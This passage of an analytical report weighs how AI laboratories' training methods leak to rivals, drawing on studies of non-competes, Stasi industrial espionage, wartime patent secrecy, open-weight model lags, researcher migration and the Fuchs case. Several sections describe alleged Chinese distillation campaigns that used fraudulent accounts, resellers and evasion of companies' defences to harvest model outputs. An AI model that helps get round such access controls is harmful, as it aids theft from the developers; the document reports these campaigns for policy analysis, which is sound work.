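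Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers, relative to inventors elsewhere. The drop was sharpest among those whose skills were specific to one company and those who worked in a narrow technical field. In an earlier draft, Marx and colleagues explain the second result with the example of a speech-recognition scientist, whose possible employers mostly compete with the current one. A programmer who knows a common language can find work in an unrelated industry without breaching a non-compete agreement.

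The experiment measured job moves, not leaks. Fewer moves should mean less know-how leaves with departing employees, but engineers who stay can still share know-how with friends at other companies, as the steel engineers did.

Employers already require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, but breaches are hard to detect or prove, so employers also use non-competes to prevent the move itself. Unlike vetting, a non-compete restrains honest and dishonest people alike. It may even restrain honest people more, because someone who plans to found a company in Beijing with stolen files has little to fear from a Michigan court. Vetting would have left nearly all of these inventors free to move.

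AI researchers at the leading laboratories are much like the speech-recognition scientist, so a non-compete would probably restrict them severely. But most of the leading American laboratories are in California, which has refused to enforce these agreements since the nineteenth century. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) note in a policy brief that every state lets employers forbid departing staff to reveal secrets, but the California laboratories cannot stop those staff from joining a competitor.

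### East Germany's industrial spies

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany responded by stealing it. The foreign intelligence branch of its security ministry, the Stasi, ran a science and technology department with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988, and a large network of informants in the West.

Most of the informants were male salaried employees, typically engineers or people with science degrees, and many held mid-level jobs. One worked for Texas Instruments, another for the electronics company AEG-Telefunken. After East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Stasi relied more on recruiting West Germans, particularly at universities. A check before hiring has the best chance of catching people recruited as students, because they would already have been spies when a company first hired them.

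East German factories could place orders for material to be obtained by espionage. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. During 1988, informants delivered chip-making technology and what seems to have been a sample chip.

The Stasi recorded the material it received in a database that survived the fall of the regime by luck. The database covers 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and a few keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the spying was worth to the East German economy.

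They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In a 2017 draft that sets out the method in detail, Glitz and Meyersson matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries and counted how many items arrived for each industry over three years, per million euros of its output. They then looked at how the productivity gap between West and East Germany changed in that industry over the next three years. In simplified form, the equation is:

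change in gap = ρ × (items received ÷ output) + other influences

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, so a negative ρ means spying helped the East catch up. The other influences include each country's patenting, the initial gap, a separate trend for each industry, and anything that affected all industries in a given year.

The draft estimates ρ at about −0.049. For an industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation), the ratio of West to East German productivity was about 7% lower after three years than it would otherwise have been.

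In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. According to the draft, East German industry was then roughly 35% as productive as West German industry, so without the spying it would have been about 30% as productive. That is a large effect for a department of a few hundred people.

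### How far to trust the East German result

The Stasi did not choose industries at random. The estimate would overstate the effect of the spying if the Stasi sent spies mainly into industries that were about to catch up anyway, and understate it if a burst of West German innovation both widened the gap and gave the spies more to steal.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. The first used only the pattern of informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before it could know what would happen over the next two decades. The second used informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, although the differences could be due to chance.

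They also checked whether Stasi reports predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries, such as France and Japan, relative to West Germany. East Germany did not share its material with these countries, so the reports should have had no effect there, and overall they found no reliable one. Productivity figures from a planned economy deserve some suspicion, but these came from a later reconstruction that relied largely on confidential records instead of published statistics.

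The second method showed that when productive informants stopped reporting, the flow of information about their industry fell sharply over the following years, so the Stasi evidently had trouble replacing them. Most informants had specialised training and careers at particular companies, so the Stasi could not easily move them to another industry. This counts against the worry that an intelligence service will switch to another route whenever vetting blocks one, although a richer service with good hackers might recover faster.

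But company insiders were not the only sources. The most prolific, who supplied 5,344 items, worked at the East German embassy in Washington, where no company could have vetted him. The study therefore measures the value of the whole network of informants, and the share due to insider theft is unknown.

### A few good secrets

Most of what the spies sent was of little use. From 1980 the Stasi graded many of the items, and it rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable". In the draft, a "very valuable" item had roughly 70 times the effect of the average item. Items rated "valuable" or "average" had no clear effect, yet items of low value seemed to help somewhat, so the grades were probably a rough guide. Still, the published version also concludes that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit.

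The informants' output was just as uneven, with a median of four items over an entire career and an average of 52. If a handful of people also supplied the best material, catching 40% of informants could prevent nearly all of the damage or almost none, depending on which ones a company caught. This favours concentrating scrutiny on the people with access to the most valuable secrets. They are not necessarily senior, since many Stasi informants held middling posts.

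Spying helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany. In the draft, the effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps was about 12 times the effect in the quarter with the largest gaps, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who could almost make something themselves were presumably better able to use a stolen design.

Electronics attracted far more of the Stasi's spying effort than any other industry, but West German electronics was still about five times as productive as East German electronics in 1989, and the gap had widened since 1972. The draft estimates that without the spying, West German electronics would have been between six and seven times as productive.

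### What spying did to East German research

Industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents in the following years. Stealing seems to have replaced some domestic research. The Stasi was proud of this and estimated that it had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending.

Historians have judged East Germany's industrial espionage less favourably than Glitz and Meyersson do. Kristie Macrakis argued that high-tech espionage was ultimately a failure, because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and because money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson confirm that the programme harmed domestic research but still judge it a success on balance. Their draft estimates that it was worth about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988. The foreign intelligence branch's last chief put the branch's yearly operating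 budget at around 31 million marks, in a mixture of East and West German currency. That figure may leave out a lot, but the return looks high enough that a government in the same position would want to keep spying.

Because of this effect on research, preventing theft also gains less time than the simple model suggests. The model assumes that a rival's own research continues at the same pace whether or not its spies succeed. According to the draft, East German industry would have done more research of its own without the stolen material, which would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity loss. A Chinese laboratory that could no longer obtain American methods would likewise have more reason to look for them itself.

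### What theft costs the victim

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industrial espionage had no effect on West German productivity, probably because East and West German companies seldom competed for the same customers. Today's companies compete internationally, so a theft can cost the victim much more.

Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American companies, about 79% of them attributed to China. They compared the publicly traded victims with other companies in the same industry. Within five years of a successful theft, a victim's revenue was about 40% lower than expected from this comparison. Research spending fell by a similar amount, but more gradually, and that estimate is less certain.

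In 38 of the 164 cases the attempt failed, for instance because the police arrested an employee before he could deliver the files. Companies in these cases showed no such decline. This makes it less likely that spies just target companies that are about to shrink, although companies with weak security might also be badly run in other ways. The comparison also gives some idea of what preventing a theft is worth.

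A minority of thefts seem to do most of the harm, as with the Stasi's best items. Kao and Tadepalli found revenue losses only in cases where the victim claimed above-median damages.

Like court records, the 164 cases include only detected espionage, so they do not show how common theft is or how often espionage succeeds in general. The 77% success rate covers only known attempts. The cases include both hacking and theft by insiders.

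Victims did not hire fewer Chinese science and engineering graduates relative to their revenue, and they did not leave the Chinese market. The data do not cover vetting or computer security, which some victims may have improved without saying so.

### Inventions the government kept secret

A government can also try to protect know-how by forbidding people to disclose it. In the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in every 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. Technical staff from four agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. The inventor received no patent until the order ended, had no right of appeal, and risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders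 at once, but kept those on atomic research and a few others.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) found that companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. Companies that took no part in wartime research reacted most strongly, perhaps because they had no government customer for inventions they could not sell elsewhere.

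Other inventors also built less on secret inventions. Those kept secret for a long time received fewer citations from later patents, which Gross attributes to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. An order from 1945 might last only a few months, while one from 1940 could last five years.

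The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross looked for technical terms that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, and found that they rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until after the war. This is good evidence about publication, but it would not reveal espionage, because a spy would have passed on a design without publishing it. It could also miss some independent rediscoveries, since an American who made the same invention and applied for a patent would probably have received a secrecy order too.

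The Patent Office based secrecy orders on the invention and did not have to judge the inventor's character, although other agencies may well have checked people who did military work. The apparent success of the orders is therefore evidence for controlling information under threat of prison, but gives little evidence about whether vetting works.

### Why these studies do not add up to a share

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Could vetting affect it? |
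|---|---|---|---|
| Almeida and Kogut | Engineers' moves between companies | Patent citations | Hardly, if most of those who move are honest |
| Marx and colleagues | Whether employers could enforce non-competes | Inventors' job moves | Hardly |
| Glitz and Meyersson | The number of items that informants supplied | The productivity gap between industries in West and East Germany | Yes, for informants employed by the target |
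| Kao and Tadepalli | Whether a known espionage attempt succeeded | Revenue and research spending | Yes for insiders, no for hackers |
| Gross | Which inventions were secret, and for how long | Later patents, citations and technical terms | No |

A large effect in one row does not show that its route matters more than another, because nobody can convert patent citations into points of productivity. To measure theft's share directly, researchers would have to track the same secrets through every route and record which route first delivered each one to a rival, but thieves and their customers have strong reasons to prevent this.

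The East German case comes closest to isolating theft from other channels. Glitz and Meyersson point out that trade, foreign investment and migration, which normally spread technology between countries, were largely absent between East and West Germany. Theft therefore probably accounted for a large share of the technology that reached the East, but this may not hold where people and ideas travel freely.

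In the leakage model, the benefit of vetting depends heavily on how fast a method leaks by other routes. Suppose that without vetting, spies would obtain the method at a rate of 1/15 per month, and that vetting prevents 40% of that theft. If a closed border limits leaks by all other routes to a combined 1/60 per month, theft makes up 80% of the leak rate, and vetting extends the method's expected life from 12 months to 17.6. If the other routes leak at 1/5 per month, theft makes up only 25%, and the same vetting extends the expected life from 3.8 months to 4.2.

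Vetting therefore becomes more useful when a company or government also limits the other routes by which secrets leak. But limiting those routes restricts honest people, as non-competes and secrecy orders do, and many supporters favor vetting partly because it promises to leave trustworthy people alone.

### What may carry over to AI

The finding that theft helps most when the thief is close behind probably applies to AI. The best Chinese laboratories have engineers who could recognise a good training method and use it. They might also benefit faster than East German factories did. In the 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson found a weaker effect of spying when they looked only one year ahead, presumably because a factory needs time to change its production. An AI laboratory can try a new training method on computers it already owns.

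The size of the East German effect is much less likely to apply to AI. Chinese researchers read the same published papers as Americans, and some have studied or worked in the United States, so they have far more legal ways to learn American methods than East Germans had in the 1970s. Estimating how quickly frontier methods spread in these ways requires evidence from the AI industry.

AI methods also go out of date quickly. Kao and Tadepalli found that theft reduced revenue most in industries that spend relatively little on research. They suggest that a stolen technology matters less where companies soon replace it, though they acknowledge other explanations. AI companies spend heavily on research, so losing a single method may hurt them less than it would hurt a paint manufacturer. A spy who stays for years and keeps sending new methods, as the Stasi's best informants did, could do more damage.

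Gross's results are relevant to AI laboratories mainly as a warning that secrecy can hold back research. The laboratories already keep their best methods from outsiders, so a secrecy order might not change much about what outsiders learn. Compartmentalisation also hides methods from colleagues, who cannot improve a method they have never heard of. The wartime orders also covered inventions described in patent applications, with a title and a clear owner. Such an order would be harder to enforce on a compact idea that nobody has written down.

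## How fast frontier AI methods reach rivals, and by what routes

Outsiders cannot observe secret methods spreading between AI laboratories, but they can test the models each laboratory releases. Several groups use such tests to estimate how long rivals take to match the best American models, and most estimates fall between three and ten months. These estimates show roughly how long a company keeps its lead, but they are a poor guide to how long its methods stay secret, because a rival can match a model without knowing how its developer trained it.

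### Measuring the gap

Most of the estimates concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers send questions to the models. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them also roughly measures how far China is behind the frontier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so being American did not give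 Amazon quick access to the best methods.

The length of the gap depends on the date chosen. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) says in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the model was already on show on 24 October, which would make the gap 53 days.

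The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two other Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

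Tests that developers can see in advance understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

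### Why the gap is not a secret's lifetime

These comparisons measure from a model's release, which may come long after the company discovered the methods behind it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and suggests a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5. If a rival matches a model with a 114-day delay three months after its release, nearly seven months have passed since the end of training. The rival may also hold back its own model for testing, which makes it look further behind than it is.

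A rival that learns a method still has to train a model with it before it can match a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a plausible length for that training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared less than two months after the model it matched, so Moonshot had probably settled most of Kimi's design before it could examine the other model.

A company with less computing power would fall behind even if it knew every secret. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai's name in China) combined, according to Epoch AI.

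A simple model gives an idea of the sizes involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the usual assumption, C = A × T, where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power used in training. Suppose A grows 2.83-fold a year and T grows 4.1-fold, which are two historical trends for language models. The frontier then advances 11.6-fold a year. If a rival has 1/k of the leader's computing power and gets each method d years late, it trails the frontier by

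lag in years = (ln k + 1.04d) ÷ 2.45

where 1.04 is the natural logarithm of 2.83 and 2.45 is that of 11.6.

| Rival's computing power | Delay in getting methods | Resulting lag in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| A third | None | 5.4 months |
| A third | 6 months | 7.9 months |
| A tenth | None | 11.3 months |

A three-month gap between two companies with equal computing power would mean that methods arrive about seven months late. A company with a third of the leader's computing power would trail by more than five months even if the leader had no secrets. The leading Chinese laboratories trail by less than that with less computing power than their American rivals, so they must be compensating somehow. The gap alone doesn't show whether they have good methods of their own, train on American models' answers, or tune their models to the tests.

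According to 佘, Moonshot said that K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, improved mainly because of the company's own design innovations, which included a new way of adjusting the weights during training and a more efficient form of attention. If so, Moonshot closed much of the gap with different solutions from those of its American rivals, whose secrets may not have leaked.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

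Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a new method spreading between frontier laboratories. They work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem repeatedly and a program rewards successful attempts.

| Date | Event | What rivals could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2024 | Every major laboratory is publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering | The general direction |
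| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | That the approach works, and how well |
| 20 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a paper on its training | Most of a working recipe |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek releases an improved R1 | That further training of the same kind pays off |

OpenAI's direction was visible before the release. Cloutier and colleagues point to a paper OpenAI had published on rewarding correct steps in a solution, and to its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that search ahead before they move. A hire can therefore reveal a company's plans to rivals, even if the person hired says nothing.

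OpenAI gave away more when it released o1. It announced that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that the model improved both with more training and with more time to think. It kept the detailed recipe secret and showed customers only a summary of the model's raw reasoning. But customers could test the answers, and every competitor now knew that the approach was worth a large investment. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after one had shown it was possible. A company can't keep this kind of information secret and still sell the product.

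Several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic took about two weeks to reproduce the method. If so, a strong laboratory needed little beyond the announcement and what it already knew, although gossip or new hires may have helped.

DeepSeek took longer to produce a public model. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier at its release, exactly the time since o1-preview came out. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, the first R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and only the improved version of May 2025 closed the gap, after 8.5 months. DeepSeek also seems to have used much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for R1 and guesses ten times as many for o1.

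OpenAI has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek found the same one or a different one that works about as well. They also cannot tell whether DeepSeek had inside information. But rivals did have a lawful path to reasoning models. By September 2024 they had the published research and a working example, and from January 2025 they also had DeepSeek's paper.

Something similar had already happened in biology. Google DeepMind at first described only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and a component for handling three-dimensional structure, but not the exact design or the training techniques. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The roughly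 ten-point gap gives some idea of how much the undisclosed details mattered, though the academics also had less computing power.

Since then, open-weight developers seem to have become faster at copying each new kind of model. They took more than a year to match an early version of ChatGPT and 8.5 months to match the first reasoning models. Once AI agents became the main product, open-weight developers matched the two leading closed models of late 2025 in 4.8 and 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each generation, but they drew that trend from three data points and chose the models and tests themselves.

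All these advances were visible to customers. A method that only makes training cheaper changes nothing customers can see, so rivals may not learn that it exists. Such methods could stay secret for much longer, and theft would then account for a larger share of their leakage.

### How much progress came from published ideas

Public records can also show how much of AI's past progress depended on secrets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to use innovations described in the research literature to account for an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This is the same trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a doubling every eight months.

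Researchers trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing power. The researchers also trained models of several sizes to see whether an improvement mattered more as models grew, and extended the results to the scale of 2023 models.

| Published change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
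|---|---|
| Replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | About 3,360-fold |

Published ideas therefore account for a factor of 3,360 in the 22,000-fold gain. Because efficiency gains multiply, it makes more sense to measure the share from published ideas in doublings. They supply 11.7 of the 14.4 doublings, or 81%. The remaining gain is a factor of about 6.5.

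Secret methods could account for some of that remainder. Gundlach and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations, such as better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, many small innovations they did not count, and errors in extending results from small models to large ones. They also cite a critic who thinks the original estimate could be about ten times too high. If so, published ideas would explain all of the corrected estimate, leaving no remainder.

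The finding is weaker evidence about today's secrets. The study covers methods up to 2023, when the leading laboratories published more of their work than they do now, and it leaves out reasoning models and most uses of reinforcement learning. The researchers also searched the literature for the causes of progress, so they were bound to find published ones.

The second row of the table covers a valuable method that anyone could pass on in one sentence. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind reported that a company with more computing power should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Earlier advice had put too little of the increase into data. By this estimate, the method was worth a 3.7-fold gain. DeepMind published it, but a company that made the same discovery today might not.

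*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looks for secrets more directly by dividing differences between models into computing power, progress shared by all developers, technology particular to one developer, and factors specific to one model. Developers' own technology matters less at the frontier than among smaller, cheaper models, where it contributes as much to efficiency as shared progress does. A developer's advantage may come from good data or skilled engineers as well as secret methods, so secrets probably account for at most half of these efficiency gains.

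A secret's value to a rival also depends on the rival's computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older design grew from about eightfold in small models to 352-fold at the scale of 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the methods and T is the level of computing power. Better methods then help only until A reaches T. If T is 4, raising A from 4 to 10 leaves C at 16, but if T is 10, the same improvement raises C from 40 to 100. If this formula held, a Chinese laboratory short of chips would gain little from stealing methods designed for the largest American data centres. It would gain more from the methods that make small models efficient, and proprietary technology also seems to matter most for small models.

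Some of this dependence on scale may result from what researchers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories found methods suited to large scales because they were building ever larger models. Companies with fewer chips would look for different methods, and DeepSeek has produced several that save computing power.

The results of large experiments are valuable to a rival even without the method. An improvement that works only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory may need an expensive experiment to discover its worth. An employee who mentions over dinner that a known idea works at scale could spare a competitor that experiment without revealing anything that sounds like a secret.

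### Researchers who change jobs and countries

Epoch AI lists gossip and job moves among the ways that methods spread. Its evidence on job moves is mostly about incentives, with a few examples. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, which has far less computing power, and others have moved from universities to the richest laboratories. Researchers therefore carry know-how both into and out of the richest laboratories, but those laboratories can pay more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

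There is more public data on where researchers come from than on how often they change employers. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that 70% of researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. "Foreign-educated" can include Americans who studied abroad.

Just Security's other figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The tracker counts conference authors by where they studied, so it includes academics and misses laboratory staff who no longer publish. A first degree from a Chinese university also does not establish a researcher's nationality or loyalty.

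According to the article, 72% of China-educated AI researchers also now work at American institutions. That would leave only 28% in China and every other country, which seems low given how many strong laboratories China has. The figure may describe a narrower group, such as researchers who went abroad. Epoch AI claims only that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

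Both versions suggest that most of these researchers do not soon take what they know back to China. But the percentages measure how many are in the United States at one time, not how many leave each year. If only 2% of a group of 1,000 went home each year, Chinese laboratories would still gain 20 experienced people, and background checks would probably have cleared nearly all of them.

### Would excluding foreign researchers help?

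According to Just Security, members of the Trump administration suggested going beyond vetting and keeping foreign staff away from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026.

Anthropic then briefly had to cut off its foreign employees' access to two of its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it also suspended the models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, too soon to show whether researchers would leave over such a rule.

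The argument for excluding foreign nationals is that a foreign state can pressure its own citizens more easily than it can pressure Americans, for example through relatives at home. Removing their access would close that route without anyone having to judge their characters. Fewer people would also know each secret. However, a state could still bribe Americans, and much of the know-how that leaks through conversation or new products would leak anyway.

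Just Security argues that exclusion would push talented people towards foreign competitors. China already recruits researchers through government programmes such as Qiming, including some with no previous ties to the country. Nobody seems to have measured how many would go.

The effect of excluding a researcher depends on when it happens. A researcher whom a laboratory refuses to hire can't take its secrets abroad, having never learned them. But the laboratory loses their talent, which could speed up independent rediscovery at the laboratory that hires them instead. A researcher who loses access after three years takes with them what they learned in that time.

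Suppose a laboratory dismisses 200 foreign researchers. If 0.5% of them are spies, which is Dean's rough estimate for a leading company's staff, the laboratory removes one spy on average. If 5% of the others join a laboratory in a rival country, about ten people arrive there with whatever they remember. Dismissal could still be the better choice, because the spy might have sent complete files for years and the emigrants' knowledge soon goes out of date. But the emigrants bring tacit knowledge and can work openly for the rival, which a spy inside an American company cannot do. With ten emigrants for every spy, the case for dismissing existing staff looks weak unless spies are much more common among them than Dean estimates or few of them would go abroad.

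Excluding people by nationality would also make vetting less useful, because it would remove many of those whose foreign contacts are worth examining.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require an insider, because a rival can query a model and train its own on the answers. Companies often legitimately distil their own models into smaller ones, but according to Just Security, the distillation campaigns that American companies disclosed in February 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts and evasion of the companies' defences.

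Distillation uses modest amounts of data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), to distil R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

How well distillation works depends on the size of the student model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for schools. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut a company's computing needs several-fold, but doubts it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A company probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

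The US government considers distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, central to China's progress. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese organisations of distillation campaigns, after OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). China's embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

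In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

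The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, none of which involves vetting employees.

The warning is less convincing as an explanation of DeepSeek-R1. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared months after the first R1 and can only have contributed to later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have contributed to the first R1, but they were not reasoning models. The reasoning model o1 is not listed. DeepSeek may well have improved R1 with data from American models without learning its central method from them.

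The timing also limits what Moonshot could have taken for Kimi K3. The agencies say it extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing K3 on 21 August, and Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for 18 days in between. Moonshot therefore had less than two months to collect the data, train on it and release the model. It could have used the data to refine K3 near the end of training, but it could hardly have used it to design the model.

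American companies then tightened their defences, and Chinese developers released no flagship model for two months. Many observers took the pause as a sign that Chinese companies depended on distillation. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro refutes this, because Moonshot improved its model while the defences were in place. The improvement is some evidence against dependence, but Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier or got around the defences.

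Withholding a model from the public makes it harder to distill, but does not stop others from developing similar abilities. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind within five months. Z.ai could still have learned from other American models, and the US agencies say it did.

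Distillation copies a model's abilities without revealing the methods behind them, so it does not strictly leak an algorithmic secret. But the owner may still lose most of the commercial advantage those methods provided. Counting only leaked secrets would therefore overstate how useful vetting is to a company that mainly cares about its lead.

### Theft that looks like diffusion

The main objection to this evidence is that some apparent diffusion may be undetected theft. A laboratory that received a stolen method would probably run its own experiments, adapt the method and present the result as original research. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Mahmood listed traditional espionage and distillation among the ways China obtains American AI technology.

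Even a few hidden thefts could considerably change the estimate of how much leakage vetting would prevent. Suppose ten methods reach a rival and, according to the public record, one was stolen and nine spread through papers, products and job moves. If that record is right, vetting that prevents 40% of thefts would prevent 4% of the leakage. If three of the nine were actually stolen, it would prevent 16%.

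American companies are also more likely to notice distillation than theft by someone who memorizes secrets, because all of a copier's queries pass through the company's own servers. This is partly why there are many public accusations of distillation and few of espionage.

Some evidence counts against widespread theft of the reasoning method. DeepSeek published a detailed account of R1's training, which would have been risky if the method were stolen, because OpenAI's researchers could have recognised it. In its February 2026 memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. But this evidence is weak, since a company that recognised its own method might keep quiet to avoid confirming that it works.

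The speed of lawful copying also limits how much a rival could have gained from a hidden theft. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, and it is unlikely that all of them had spies at OpenAI. If DeepSeek stole the recipe, it probably saved months of work rather than years. This limit does not apply to unpublished methods that customers cannot detect. A rival might take years to find such a method by itself, and if it stole one, the public record would probably show only that its models had become unusually cheap to train.

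## Vetted secret programmes: the atomic bomb, cryptography and the gas centrifuge

Historians have had decades to trace how some older secrets got out, and the dates are fairly clear for three of them: the design of the atomic bomb, two discoveries in cryptography, and the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Governments vetted at least some of the people who knew these secrets. A spy gave away the bomb design before the bomb was first tested. Outsiders rediscovered the cryptographic methods without any known theft. The centrifuge spread through theft, rediscovery and an engineer's return to his home country.

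### A spy who passed vetting

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, joined Britain's bomb project and went to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier in Santa Fe a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). The United States tested that design the next month and used it on Nagasaki in August.

British security had cleared Fuchs without checking him carefully. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) reports that MI5, the security service, had information from Germany that he had been a Communist Party member, and that its files show it never investigated him properly. His manager, the physicist Rudolf Peierls, pressed for the clearance. Peierls recalled telling officials that Fuchs would be no use unless he knew exactly what the project was trying to do (Spartacus Educational, *Klaus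 Fuchs*). Fuchs started secret work before the checks were complete, according to *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*. The Americans then relied on Britain's assurance that it had cleared its whole team. When Fuchs needed access for another visit in 1947, they approved him 16 days after the British request.

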